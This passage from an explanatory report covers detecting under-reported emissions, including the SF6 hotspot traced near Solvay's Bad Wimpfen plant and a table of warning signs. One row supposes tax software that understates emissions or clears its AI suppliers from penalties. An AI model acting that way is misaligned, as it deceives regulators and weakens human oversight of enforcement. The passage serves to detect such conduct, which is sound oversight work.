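A third of the 2023 total is about 30 tonnes, which would cost about $30 million at $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The chemical company Solvay, which has a plant in the area at Bad Wimpfen, reported emitting 56 kilograms that year, according to *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn* on the news aggregator Particle.news. It would have owed about $55,000 on that amount. The state environment ministry says the study can't conclusively attribute the gas to a single plant, although inspectors reportedly found previously unknown releases at Solvay's.

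Comparing only national totals would have missed this. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, confirmed the source but judged the country's overall figure plausible, so the error was mainly in where the gas was thought to come from. Finding the source did not quickly stop the emissions. Scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt first noticed signs of them in 2020, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. In September 2026, Spiegelsberger (2026) reported in a campaign group's article, *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, that the state had acted but the leaks were not fully closed.

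Air monitoring stations are best suited to tracking a rare gas with few sources. Carbon dioxide has many sources, including cars and boilers, so one data centre's emissions would be hard to pick out. Meixner and colleagues note that no law requires countries to compare their reported emissions with measurements of the air. Such a law would let outsiders look for discrepancies without waiting for a university to study them.

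Several other comparisons could warn that a charge is failing, though each can also have an innocent cause.

| What to compare | What a gap could mean | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions and fuel bought | The firm or its software understates emissions. | The firm stored or resold fuel. |
| Reported emissions and pollution nearby | The same, or a leak that nobody has noticed. | Another source lies upwind. |
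| Penalties for AI suppliers and for similar firms | Officials avoid confronting suppliers, or the software clears them. | The suppliers run cleaner plants. |
| Revenue and measured pollution over several years | Firms are hiding tonnes, which lowers revenue before pollution rises. | The government cut the rate. |
| Days needed to switch to a backup, from one rehearsal to the next | The office is becoming more dependent. | Staff are still learning a new system. |

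An outsider needs enough cases to tell favoritism from luck. Suppose each ordinary plant has an independent one-in-five chance of paying a penalty in a given year. If a supplier owns ten otherwise similar plants and enforcers treat them equally, there is about an 11 percent chance that none of them pays a penalty that year. With 30 plants, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

Fuel purchases and penalties are often confidential, so a government would have to publish them before outsiders could make these comparisons. Most of the signs also appear only after a firm has begun to underpay. Rehearsing the switch to the backup can give an earlier warning. If it took two days last year and takes three weeks now, the tax office has become easier to threaten, even if every polluter has paid in full.
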